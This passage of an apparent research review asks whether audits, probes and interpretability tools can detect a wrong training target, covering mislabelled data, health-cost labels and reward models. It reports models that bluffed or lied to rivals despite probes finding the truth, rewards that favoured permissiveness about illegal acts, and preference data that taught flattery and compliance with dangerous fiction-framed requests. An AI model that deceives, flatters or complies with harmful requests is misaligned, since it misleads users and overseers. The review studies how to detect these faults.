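| Reliance on inputs that measure access | These inputs don't help to predict new labels | These inputs do help to predict new labels |
| An unused representation of Y* | Using it would bring predictions closer to the labels | Using it would take predictions further from the labels |

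The first three entries in the last column would also be true of a sound model with the right target. Such a model fits its labels, behaves the same after retraining and uses inputs that help. Such evidence can show that a bug is present or unlikely, but can't distinguish a wrong target from a right one without some knowledge of Y*.

Disagreement between a model's predictions and the labels is informative only on new cases, because a large network can memorize the labels it trained on. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on data in which between 8 and 58 per cent of the labels were wrong. By the end of training, the models' predictions disagreed with at most 1.9 per cent of the labels. After two passes through the data, the disagreement had been close to the true share of wrong labels, such as 39.5 per cent when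 39.4 per cent were wrong.

A model's disagreement with its labels can also mean that the model is right and the labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are exceptions to a pattern the model has learned from the others. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, a strong model could average out errors it found unpredictable but was likely to copy errors that were easy to simulate. When healthcare cost is used as the label for need, the errors are easy to simulate because past visits and spending help predict who will get less care than they need, so a model would probably start learning them early.

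Retraining a model with different random seeds can fail to show that its target was wrong. D'Amour and colleagues' reasoning implies that a wrong target should damage every copy in the same way, but Bottman and Oblomkov found an exception. When the reward favoured bluffing only slightly, runs that differed only in their random seed ended up with different levels of honesty. Training also improved the model's honest attempts, and chance determined whether they improved fast enough to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing replaced them. An inspector who saw the fault in only some copies might have blamed a bug, although the reward was at fault in all of them.

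The remove-and-retrain test from the biographies example also applies to an input such as specialist visits. If a model retrained without visits predicts new patients' costs less accurately, visits carry real information about cost. This would happen if the target were wrong, but also if visits were a good sign of illness.

Ordinary errors can also produce an unused representation of the right answer, which looks like the most promising evidence of a wrong target. Villuri and colleagues asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, though half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AU-ROC of 0.96. Nobody disputes the right answers, so the fault was in the model rather than in a target. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked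 out the correct value in 74 per cent of the trials that a model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Using the hidden answer has a different effect in these cases than in the puzzle experiment. In Villuri and colleagues' model, the tendency to say yes outweighed the evidence, and shifting one threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the collapsed puzzle models, training suppressed honest answers because they would have earned less than bluffs on average. An inspector could therefore replace a model's output with a probe's reading and see whether it matches Y better or worse. But to train the probe, the inspector needs true values of Y* for some cases, just as an outcome audit does.

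Villuri and colleagues also found that most of the hidden answer could be recovered from the model's outputs. The model's relative preference for "yes" over "no", measured from its output probabilities, had an AU-ROC of 0.89. The probe's AU-ROC was higher by 0.076 in the smallest of the three models they compared this way, and by 0.008 in the largest.

A probe may also succeed by calculating the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the right answer to a sum when the model had given a wrong one, but adds that the probes might have computed it from the numbers in the question. The two-weight cost model is an extreme case because the number of conditions is one of its inputs. A probe for that number would succeed perfectly, whether or not the hospital means the number of conditions by "need".

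Jayabahu also tested whether pushing a model's activations along the probe direction that best revealed the true bit would change its answers. In the model that lied to every rival, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### One calculation, several explanations

Suppose an inspector has perfect access to a model and unlimited time. There may still be more than one correct account of what it computes. The cost formula gave 1,500 for each condition and 300 for each visit. Now define a patient's extra visits as the number of visits beyond one per condition. The same formula becomes

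cost = 1,800 × conditions + 300 × extra visits

P has five conditions and four visits too few, so the formula gives 9,000 − 1,200 = 7,800. Q has four conditions and three extra visits, which gives 7,200 + 900 = 8,100. These scores and every other patient's are the same as before.

The two accounts suggest different things about the target. In the first, visits look like one more sign of illness, so a reader may see nothing wrong. In the second, the model subtracts 1,200 because P has seen too few specialists, which looks like a penalty for poor access to care. No experiment on the model can distinguish the accounts, because both imply the same effect for every change to its inputs.

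Large networks have this problem on a much greater scale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that for most common questions about how a network works, the available evidence fits more than one explanation. Networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour. A researcher looking for the one responsible may find any of them, and switching off a part that seemed essential may change nothing because another takes over. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Explanations can also change radically when developers retrain a network from a new random start, so a difference between two copies' explanations is poor evidence that the copies themselves differ, and it is safer to compare their predictions.

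Jayabahu tested two kinds of probe on a single model given 14 versions of its instructions. One was fitted afresh for each version, and the other was fitted once on a reference version. On one version, both probes were perfectly accurate in conversations with the ally, but in conversations with the rival the fresh probe had an AU-ROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. An inspector would have thought the model no longer represented the truth if they had only the fresh probe, and would have noticed nothing wrong if they had only the fixed one.

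Some apparent discoveries don't reflect anything the model learned. Méloux and colleagues fitted a probe to a language network whose weights were all random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The title of their paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found statistically significant activity with the standard analysis of the day. Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network, which in their tests removed some false findings and shrank others considerably.

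That check would help an inspector who thinks that a network represents need, because a probe that does equally well on random weights has not detected anything the network learned in training. It would not help the inspector choose between the two accounts of the cost formula, since both are true of the trained model. To decide which account is the better guide to the target, a doctor would have to judge whether a patient with five conditions ought to see a specialist about five times a year.

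## Whether explanation methods and label-error detectors respond to wrong labels

Researchers can test a debugging tool by planting a fault and checking whether the tool, or a person using it, finds the fault. Several such tests have planted wrong labels, so they are the closest available tests of whether inspection can reveal a bad training target. Nearly all of them corrupt only some of the labels, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

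### Heatmaps of birds and dogs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by where they enter. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or labels. Model contamination is a defect in the weights, such as a coding error that resets some weights to random values. Test-time contamination is a mismatch between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was built for. A label that records the wrong quantity would fall under data contamination, but the only label errors the team tested were individual mistakes.

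Researchers trained one network to tell birds from dogs using correct labels, and another with 10 per cent of the training labels flipped. For the images with flipped labels, they compared the two networks' feature attributions, which were heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to a prediction. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested, so someone inspecting a heatmap would have had little chance of noticing the wrong label.

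A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network relies on, and a network will probably rely on the animal whether it has learned to label it a bird or a dog. The same methods did respond when the network used the wrong part of the image. The team put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, so the labels could refer to either the animal or the background, and the heatmaps then highlighted the backgrounds. A model of health costs is more like the network trained on wrong labels, since it uses many of the same diagnoses as a model of health needs would.

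The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but overwhelmingly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on backgrounds, and some would still have sold it, although most reported that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in a task where they have no expertise. Someone reviewing health-cost scores cannot rely on spotting wrong predictions, because an error in a score for need isn't visible like a pug labelled as a beagle.

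Later work has not made heatmaps much better at this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied seven attribution methods to images that a network had misclassified. On review, people tended to agree with the network rather than the label. Some of the labels were wrong, but many were right even though the image suggested otherwise. The heatmaps did not show whether the network or the label was wrong.

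More progress has come from tracing predictions to training examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. The method identified harmful examples behind misclassifications and revealed shortcuts that conventional attribution had missed. The 2020 team had tried a simpler method in an appendix, ranking the training images with influence functions. For 50 mislabelled images, an inspector working down the ranking would have had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set.

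### Finding the labels that don't fit

That ranking used self-influence, which estimates how much a training example affects the model's error on that same example. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains why this should find mistakes. In a mislabelled example, the features and label are related differently than in correct examples. If the mistakes are random, the relationship also differs between mislabelled examples, so the model can fit each mistake only by learning it individually. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly assumes that a mislabelled example is an outlier in its assigned class. Both papers tested the idea by mislabelling 10 per cent of the training examples.

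Detectors can also respond to real labelling mistakes made by people. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures how much each example adds to the variety of directions in which the training data pull a network's weights. Of the 100 examples that added most, 94.4 per cent had wrong human labels, compared with 39.7 per cent of all the examples tested.

These signals depend on when and how someone measures them. Influence scores estimate the effect of a change to training, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) finds that their success at detecting wrong labels varies with which change is meant. Self-influence also weakens once a network has memorized its wrong labels, because the network's error on them is then close to zero. Li and colleagues, whose classifiers had memorized nearly all of their wrong labels, designed an audit for this situation. It uses the finished model and its labelled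 training examples, and requires no clean labels or further training.

The audit starts from the gradient g(y) of a training example, which says how each weight would have to change for the model to fit label y better. It ignores the signs and divides by the total size:

q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁

Dividing an example's gradient by its total size shows how the gradient is distributed across the network, regardless of how large it is. If the model gives label y the probability p, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. The division cancels that factor, so the signal remains even after the model has memorized the example.

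Next, the audit averages the patterns of all examples that share a label c, giving μ(c), and calculates a margin:

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ(y)) − max cos(q(y), μ(c)), over all other labels c

Here cos measures how alike two patterns are. The margin is positive when an example resembles others with its own label more than those with any other label. Finally, the audit gives the example the label a of the closest other class, recalculates the pattern, and flags the example if m(a) is greater than m(y). A cat labelled "dog" has the content of a cat but the error signal of a dog, so its pattern matches neither class well until it is relabelled "cat", when it matches the other cats.

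In one test, the team used a collection of small photographs in ten classes with its noisiest set of human labels, about 40 per cent of them wrong. After the networks had memorized 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong labels, the margin still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AU-ROC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the size of the gradient and self-influence. On clean training sets the audit flagged at most 1 per cent of examples.

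The table gives the AU-ROC of the full audit, which compares the two margins, and of the best rival score that also uses only the finished model. The text row averages nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Planted or natural errors | Labels wrong | Audit | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, errors spread at random | 58% | 0.995 | 0.885 |
| Ten classes, human mistakes | 39% | 0.965 | 0.843 |
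| Ten classes, 40% of five classes moved to a partner class | 20% | 0.992 | 0.956 |
| 100 classes, 40% of each moved to a similar class | 40% | 0.935 | 0.796 |
| 1,000 species, errors spread at random | 40% | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| 1,000 species, errors moved to a related species | 40% | 0.852 | 0.778 |
| Text | 37–40% | 0.723 | 0.578 |

Retraining without the flagged images also raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.5 points on average, whereas removing as many random images made little difference. The auditor needs only a few numbers per example, 24 when there are ten classes, so a hospital could commission such an audit without handing over its patients' records. But the results on text were much weaker. Once the language models had memorized their wrong labels, the audit typically flagged between 1 and 12 per cent of examples when nearly 40 per cent were wrong. A low count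 for a model trained on doctors' notes would therefore not show that few of its labels were wrong.

### Tracing a model's mistakes to a mislabelled group

Labelling errors often fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, looked for errors of this kind by starting from cases that a model gets wrong. Their method estimates how the loss on a test example k would change if training gave more weight to example j:

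influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

The gradient ∇L(j) gives the direction in which training example j pulls the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, determines how far the weights would move. The gradient ∇L(k) converts that movement into a change in the loss on test example k. A positive score means the training example makes the mistake worse. The researchers average each training example's scores over all the misclassified test examples and treat the example as suspect if its average exceeds a threshold.

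They first tried this on about 11,800 handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20 per cent of the nines as fours. At a threshold of 0.5, the method flagged almost 90 per cent of the relabelled nines and only 0.4 per cent of the other images. That amounts to over a thousand wrongly labelled images and about 40 correctly labelled ones.

Influence scores identified wrong labels less reliably in chest X-rays. The researchers relabelled 20 per cent of the images showing fluid around the lungs as having none. The relabelled images tended to have higher influence scores, but many correctly labelled images also scored highly. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. Calculating H for a network with 11 million weights was impractical, so the team used only its last layer, which may partly explain the weaker result.

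In both experiments the mislabelled "group" was a whole class, the nines or the patients with fluid, so neither tested what happens when labels are worse for, say, one ethnic group within a class. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, using data on income, employment, credit and online comments that recorded people's sex and in some cases race. They found that random label errors disturbed a model's calibration more for the smallest group than for the largest.

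They also calculated each training example's influence on a measure of how badly the model performs for a group, such as its calibration error, instead of on the loss for one test example. Ranking training examples by this influence was 10 to 40 per cent better than loss-based methods at finding examples that would improve the measure.

The health-cost algorithm had almost no disparity for this method to trace until the auditors brought in health records, because its calibration against cost was roughly the same for Black and White patients. With those records as test labels, the method might have shown which patients' costs distorted the scores most, but the auditors would already have known that the scores were distorted.

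### When wrong labels agree with one another

All these detectors rely on a conflict, either between a training label and the labels of similar examples or between the model's predictions and a set of test labels. The first kind of conflict shrinks as more of the similar examples get the same wrong label, and disappears when all of them do. Suppose annotators have labelled a randomly chosen share s of the nines as fours. A model that hasn't memorized individual images will give each nine a probability s of being a four. The gap between label and prediction is then 1 − s for a mislabelled nine and s for a correctly labelled one.

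At the 20 per cent error rate used by Jørgensen and colleagues, the gap is 0.8 for wrong labels and 0.2 for correct ones, so the mistakes stand out. At 40 per cent, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.4. Above 50 per cent, the correct labels have the larger gap and stand out instead. If annotators label every nine as a four, no gap is left.

The audit of finished models should have the same limit, although none of its experiments reached it. It treats labels as arbitrary names, so if the words "cat" and "dog" were swapped throughout a clean training set, it would flag almost nothing. If annotators had swapped the labels of 60 per cent of the cats and dogs, it would probably have flagged the 40 per cent that were right. It worked with 58 per cent of labels wrong only because the errors were spread over nine other classes, so that each wrong label applied to about 6 per cent of a class and the right one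 to 42 per cent.

Errors confined to a small group can go undetected in the same way if the inputs reveal which examples belong to it. Suppose annotators label every nine with a curled tail as a four, and only one nine in twenty has a curled tail. The wrong labels are consistent with one another, so the model can learn that a curled tail means "four". The influence method might still find them, because the model would misclassify curled nines in a correctly labelled test set. If the same annotators had also labelled the test set, the model's answers for those nines would match the labels, and there would be no mistakes to trace.

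With the label written as Y = Y* + B, the part of a label that surprises the model is

Y − E[Y|X] = (Y* − E[Y*|X]) + (B − E[B|X])

The last bracket subtracts the part of the error B that the inputs can predict. When cost replaces need as the label for every patient, much of B is predictable from past visits and spending, so the patients whose costs most understate their needs may not look unusual. A detector would mostly flag patients whose costs were surprising, such as a healthy person hit by a car. Removing those patients could make the model better at predicting ordinary costs without making it better at predicting need.

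The published failures fit this reasoning. Li and colleagues report that their audit mostly misses errors between classes that are easy to confuse. Among human labels in 100 classes, it found 54 per cent of the errors between dissimilar classes but 28 per cent of those between similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. With 1,000 species, it found 97 per cent of the labels changed to a random species but 49 per cent of those changed to a related one. On photographs that people also found difficult, it found at most 18 per cent of the wrong labels. Cost is similarly easy to confuse with need, since sicker patients usually cost more.

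The partner-class experiments are the best evidence that a tool can find systematic errors without clean labels. But most examples in each affected class kept the right label, and the mislabeled ones were chosen at random. An inspector who suspected that only some of a hospital's records used cost in place of need, perhaps because one clinic had misunderstood the instructions, might get useful results from such an audit. The model's inputs would have to contain nothing that identified the clinic, though, because otherwise the model could learn to predict cost for that clinic's records.

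### Whether people notice the faults of a model they can read

A detector that checks labels against one another doesn't use any information about what the labels are for. The main hope behind readable models is that people who know the labels' purpose will notice when something is wrong, and several experiments have tested whether people given such models do.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two or eight features, and only some people could see its formula. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But when an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model priced it far too high,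 people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the mistake.

The likely reason was information overload. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost vanished. In another experiment, people made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier trials. Both remedies could help a clinician notice a learned bug in an unusual case. A note about unusual patients would help less with a wrong target, which can mislead clinicians about ordinary patients.

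These participants were members of the public, but specialists also miss many faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists examined a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, using either an additive model's graphs or SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, as careless software might do with missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, but only 4 of the 11 identified the problem. Three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Many participants trusted the tools too readily and were inclined to deploy the model even after noticing something suspicious.

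*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a more favourable result for the same missing-values fault. Online workers who saw SHAP scores or an additive model's graphs identified the fault more reliably than those who saw only predictions or the output of LIME, another attribution method. Workers with SHAP scores were right 67 per cent of the time. A program trained to find the fault from SHAP scores was right 100 per cent of the time when given enough of them, so the explanations contained more evidence than people used.

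*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a more discouraging experiment, in which 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model, with or without interpretability tools. Those who relied on the tools' static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without tools, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem. The researchers think people stopped once they had a plausible answer. Participants who were less confident and more sceptical tended to answer more accurately, though the experiment wasn't designed to show whether scepticism was the cause.

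None of these experiments used a model that predicted its label well but had the wrong target. In the closest case, researchers asked the 11 data scientists whether a model trained on 1994 incomes would work on current data after an adjustment for inflation. Ten recognized the problem, far more than noticed the spike at age 38. The researchers had asked directly about newer data, but for the spike they had asked only how age related to income.

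## Whether a learned reward can be read for what it rewards

A language model's training target is often the output of another model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike a column of health costs, which doesn't show what produced each number, a reward model has weights and activations that an inspector can examine. Anyone with a copy can also use it to score answers that no person has rated.

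Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the usual way to train a reward model, which goes back to a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the model's estimate of a rater's choice between answers a and b is

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

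Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula represents only the raters' approval, so if they choose the longer of two equally good answers 70 per cent of the time, the best fit scores the longer answer about 0.85 higher.

Training a language model on those scores can turn a mild leaning into a strong habit. The standard objective favours high scores but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, give the ideal solution:

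new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.2, a score 0.85 higher multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 70. Real training only approximates this solution.

A reward can be wrong because the raters preferred something other than what the developers wanted, or because the reward model misjudged what raters prefer. Either error gives the language model a wrong target, since it is trained on the reward model's score. New comparisons from similar raters can reveal the second error, just as held-out labels can for any model. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* makes a related check on a fine-tuned language model, using probes to estimate the feedback signal in its activations and comparing the estimates with the true feedback. Neither check tests whether the raters preferred what the developers wanted.

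### What raters prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the preferences in seven widely used datasets. They converted each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair of answers. A small sparse autoencoder split these differences into 32 features, with about four active for any pair, and a language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

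The table gives some of their results in percentage points. LMArena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
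| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

A developer who mixed LMArena with HH-RLHF would be training on contradictory preferences about refusals. Which dataset has the wrong target depends on what the developer wants. Once the developer has decided, they can use the features to correct the data. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples that the anti-refusal feature picked out, and the resulting model scored 37 per cent higher on a safety benchmark with no loss of general performance.

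These descriptions leave some of the raters' behaviour unexplained. The features predicted raters' choices better than guessing, but the improvement was only about two thirds of that from an ordinary reward model. When raters had written down their reasons, 60 per cent of the reasons matched one of the pair's active features, against 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive ones. The researchers also can't be sure that a feature caused raters to choose an answer. This matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the preferred answers.

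Human raters don't always favour flattery. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares datasets using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreeing with the user even when the user is factually wrong scored 0.29 in data from public voting arenas but −0.36 in a dataset called MultiPref, where raters tended to prefer responses that didn't do this.

### Splitting a reward into objectives

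A preference dataset isn't always available, and a reward model may have learned something its raters never intended. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a system that works out what a reward favours from its effects. It uses the answers that successive checkpoints, or copies of the language model saved during training, give to a set of prompts, along with the reward for each answer, but it doesn't examine activations.

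Obj-Disco approximates the reward with a short list of objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length":

r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), r₂(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y))

Each rᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model assigns to an answer for one objective. C is a simple function, such as a weighted sum, that combines the scores.

Obj-Disco builds this list greedily, one objective at a time. At each step, it finds prompts on which the current list predicts the reward badly, averaged over the checkpoints. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives that might explain the change. Obj-Disco then adds the proposal that most reduces the remaining error. Suppose a reward favours long answers and, less strongly, answers that help with crimes. Once length is on the list, many of the largest errors should come from prompts about crime,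 so the next step concentrates on those.

An objective must then pass two checks. First, several other language models score answers using only the objective's description, and their average must be close to the original scores. This is meant to ensure that a person could understand the objective, although no person takes part. Second, the average score must follow a predictable trend across the checkpoints, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. This removes objectives that fluctuate without a clear relation to training.

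To test the finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new language model on the discovered objectives alone. In every setting, including several with popular open-source reward models, it earned more than 90 per cent as much of the original reward as a model trained on that reward directly. But two models can earn similar rewards while behaving differently, and the new model's answers resembled the original's only modestly. When people saw an answer from the original model and chose the most similar of four others, they picked the one from Obj-Disco's model 36 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the nearest rival and 25 per cent expected from guessing.

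Obj-Disco also found an objective that the developers probably didn't want. The researchers trained a language model with an open-source reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In one trial, the system gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It found a misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials. Asking a language model to list all the objectives at once never found one. Using a list of 15 objectives that people had written beforehand found one in 44.1 per cent of trials, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of what to look for.

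The small weight on permissiveness is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 90 per cent figure. A list without that objective might reproduce most of the reward and still omit what a safety team needed to know. The intermediate checkpoints also seem to matter. In a small comparison, the full system identified the problem in three of four trials, while a version given only the first and last checkpoints identified it in one of four.

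The list doesn't show how the permissiveness arose. Raters may have preferred answers that complied with dubious requests, or the reward model may have learned to reward compliance with harmless requests and extended this to dubious ones. To tell whether the target was wrong or the reward model learned it badly, someone would have to collect raters' choices on prompts about illegal acts and compare them with the reward model's scores.

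### Reward models made of named features

Some researchers have built reward models that are easier to read from the start. Zhang and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model, discarded the later layers, and trained the rest to predict preferences. The score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is at the end of the answer, and wᵢ is its learned weight. An inspector can list the active features for any answer and see how much each added to or subtracted from the reward, much as a doctor can with the curves of an additive model. But the first half of the language model still determines which features are active, and it is no easier to read than before.

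The features that the researchers display have sensible signs. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming have positive weights, while those for offensive language and for harmful advice have negative weights. But the names need checking, because the passages that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A reader who saw only the name might conclude that ethical answers raise the reward and miss that polite filler raises it too.

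The researchers could also edit the weights. When they changed the weight of a safety-related feature, scores for safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely moved, which is good evidence that the feature affects the reward as its name suggests. Making the model readable didn't make it worse overall. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

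*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to reduce the amount of training needed. It selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred answers and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones, then trains a small network to turn them into a score. People can look up what the features mean, but the way the network combines them is harder to interpret than a weighted sum.

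Even a clearly named feature can be good in one context and bad in another. *SAFER* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to study safety in reward models, includes a comparison between two answers about how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred answer gives tips, and the rejected one refuses, saying the activity isn't safe. An inspector who knew only that raters preferred the less cautious answer might suspect that the training target was wrong, but not after reading the pair.

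### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla and colleagues use a model's internals to examine preference data before training on it. They ran the answers in Dolci, an open-source dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, through an 8-billion-parameter language model and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features became active. They then grouped features that tend to be active together. If a group is more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, they predict that training will make the model express those features more often.

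They then trained the model on Dolci by direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how the features in its answers changed. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so the model had few examples to learn from.

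These narrower predictions nonetheless revealed problems that few people would have thought to test for. The trained model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish. In both cases, the preferred answers in Dolci encouraged the behaviour.

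More seriously, Dolci contained pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. Training on the dataset made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a user who asks how a character in a thriller might have illegally made a handgun fully automatic. The model refused before training and tried to help afterward.

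Bhalla and colleagues had some success in correcting such faults by subtracting an estimate s(x, y) of the unwanted feature from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Increasing λ, which strengthens the correction, fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing one behaviour without disturbing related ones was harder. For example, corrections aimed at bold type often also reduced emojis and tables. The team tried to reduce four narrow behaviours, including the flattery about physics, but only one fell by a statistically reliable amount.

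Goodfire, which sells software based on these methods, argues that examining data through the model's activations is better than having another language model read the data and guess what training will teach. The R² of 0.9 supports the claim that the method predicts broad changes well, but doesn't show that it needed activations to do so, since Movva and colleagues found strong preferences about refusals and formatting in other datasets using only text embeddings. Activations may have a greater advantage for narrow behaviours, but the predictions were also less accurate there.

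### When a feature only accompanies the reward

Comparing high-reward answers with low-reward ones may reveal a difference that has little to do with what the reward was for. For example, in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of machine-written reasoning, then looked for features that separated the two groups.

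Some features cleanly separated high-reward from low-reward examples, but they may not have tracked good reasoning. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases could also tell the groups apart, with an AU-ROC of 0.75 on held-out examples. Much of the difference was in whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the high-reward examples and 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. Three structural cues (length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer) gave an AU-ROC of 0.70. The features of an autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, so the researchers conclude that their own autoencoder had largely fitted the peculiarities of its training examples.

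The study was small, used single runs and did not involve human preferences, but the same confusion could easily arise with a reward model. Raters may prefer long answers because they like length itself, or because thorough answers are usually long. An inspector who has the reward model can test this by adding a paragraph of filler to an answer and scoring it again. If the score rises, the reward favours padding. Health-cost auditors can't run the equivalent test on their label, because they can't change one fact about a patient and see how the cost of care would change.

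### Looking for the reward in the finished model

Outsiders often have neither the reward model nor the preference data, so they might hope to recover the training target from the finished language model. Early results were encouraging. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or stating false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text with its activations on the same words before fine-tuning.

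The differences showed the subject of the training. A language model that received this evidence and could ask the models five questions identified the broad objective in 91 per cent of cases. Without the evidence, it did so in only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The differences probably showed the subject because every training example concerned it, so the network could fit the examples better by representing it all the time.

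Mixing ordinary text into the training material mostly removed these traces. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text already weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the investigating model typically named the general topic at best. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a wrong reward, because developers usually apply rewards across many subjects.

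A later study complicates the explanation by showing that mixing in unrelated data doesn't reliably hide a training objective. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, using several training methods but keeping each habit about equally strong. They tested the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to identify in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

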